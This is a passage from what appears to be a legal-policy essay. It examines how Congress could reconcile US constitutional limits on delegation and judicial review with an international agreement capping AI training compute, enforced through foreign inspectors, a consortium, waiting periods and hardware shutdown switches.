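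A ceiling that falls when the Director-General sees a security risk is like the bankers' declaration, while one that falls when a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP passes a listed set of tests is closer to the interest rate. Article XIII already lets the technical body test models from approved runs to see whether the thresholds need revising. But the body also chooses the tests and may update them, so it could lower the ceiling by making a test easier. Congress would therefore have to specify the tests, and Commerce should be able to repeat them. The company could still argue that scoring the tests involved too much judgement.

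The same approach could save part of the inspector's role. The statute could forbid any run whose code uses a technique that is not on a list Commerce adopted on a given date. The Chinese inspector would report the use of a forbidden technique, but could not report a company merely out of distrust. Commerce would examine the same code, and a judge could decide who was right.

### Let the President adopt the decision

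Congress could also copy the fallback it wrote for the trade panels. Under it, the inspector's refusal or the new ceiling would have no force in American law until the President adopted it. A President can sign an order within hours, so this would suit an emergency ceiling better than ordinary rulemaking. If Congress included the fallback from the start, a court that struck down the body's direct power would also know what to leave in place.

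The President would need guidance from Congress, as the Commerce Department would. If the President accepted all future decisions in advance, as Reagan and Clinton did for the trade panels, much of the original problem would return. The fallback also would not make a fine valid if only a court may impose it.

### Keep review in American courts

Ordinary review by federal judges would answer the Article III objection in both versions of the example, as long as the judges could decide questions of law and check the facts. McGinnis notes that American courts enforce foreign judgments and arbitrators' awards but refuse those that violate public policy, an exception they rarely apply. Review limited to that exception would achieve less, because it would not help a company whose code the inspector had misread. The inspector would also have to give reasons for each decision so that judges could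 review it.

A court could order Commerce to reconsider a licence, but it could not make the Chinese inspector sign. Review might also come too late. The Fifth Circuit (2026) found later review inadequate in the horseracing case and would probably do the same here. A company with a five-week run at stake would need a hearing within days. Congress could let judges suspend an order while they considered it, but an unsafe run might then continue.

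### An international monopoly on training

The MAGIC consortium would affect this company only if the company planned a training run above the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. Even then, the company would have no foreign decision to challenge, because the ban would be an act of Congress.

The delegation problem would arise if the consortium could license exceptions, lower the limit to 10^23 or send its own staff to police American data centres. The objection would be stronger than under the MIRI draft, because the company would be asking a competitor for permission. An American veto within the consortium might block a lower limit, but it could not make the other members grant a licence.

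Relying on the consortium to find facts would also be riskier. It would know more than anyone about how efficient algorithms had become, but it would benefit from a lower limit, so Commerce would need its own data to check the consortium's figures. The safest version would exempt the consortium from a ban that Congress wrote and Commerce enforced, and would give it no authority over anyone else.

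### What American control would cost

If an American official must approve the body's decisions, the United States can delay or reject them. McGinnis explains that this would worry other governments, since countries turn to international bodies because they do not trust one another's domestic officials to carry out the bargain. He compares the problem to federal law, which would work badly if each state's courts or legislature could decide whether to enforce it.

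In the example, China might have little time to respond. If Commerce licensed the run over the inspector's objection and the company used 2,000 chips instead of 100, training would finish in under two days, but the draft's complaint procedure would give the United States five days to provide clarification. The United States would face the same danger in Shanghai, since China would hardly let American inspectors stop its runs once its own inspectors had lost that power in Texas.

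Delay in adopting a new ceiling could also matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a gap this small, a government could gain a lot by taking a few months to adopt a limit its rival had already applied.

Experience with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is more encouraging. After the methyl bromide ruling, American officials could decide how far the EPA would follow the parties' decisions on exemptions. Six years later, *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* still described the protocol as an impressive feat of cooperation among more than 190 countries. But extra pesticide does gradual damage, which gives other countries time to respond, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a single forbidden AI training run could do irreversible harm.

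A waiting period could restore some of the lost assurance. Congress could bar a training run from starting for 14 days after the Chinese inspector objects, even if Commerce wants to allow it. The inspector could then delay an American company but not stop it, and China would have time to complain before training began. The draft already requires the technical body to pass all its information to both governments, so China should learn quickly of any decision to overrule its inspector. The company could still call this a delegation, but a short delay whose length Congress chose is much easier to defend than an unlimited power to refuse.

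Hardware could offer stronger assurance. Scher and colleagues mention possible safeguards against withdrawal, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, and locks that would keep the chips running only with several governments' approval. China would then depend much less on Commerce. But these devices would undo much of what the legal repairs did for the company, since no American court could reverse a shutdown.

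The two governments could also begin with measures that give nobody power over a company. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and limited information sharing. Each government would later make yearly confidential disclosures about its most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. These exchanges raise few of the constitutional objections, and after several years of them China might trust an American agency enough to accept its decision in place of a Chinese inspector's.
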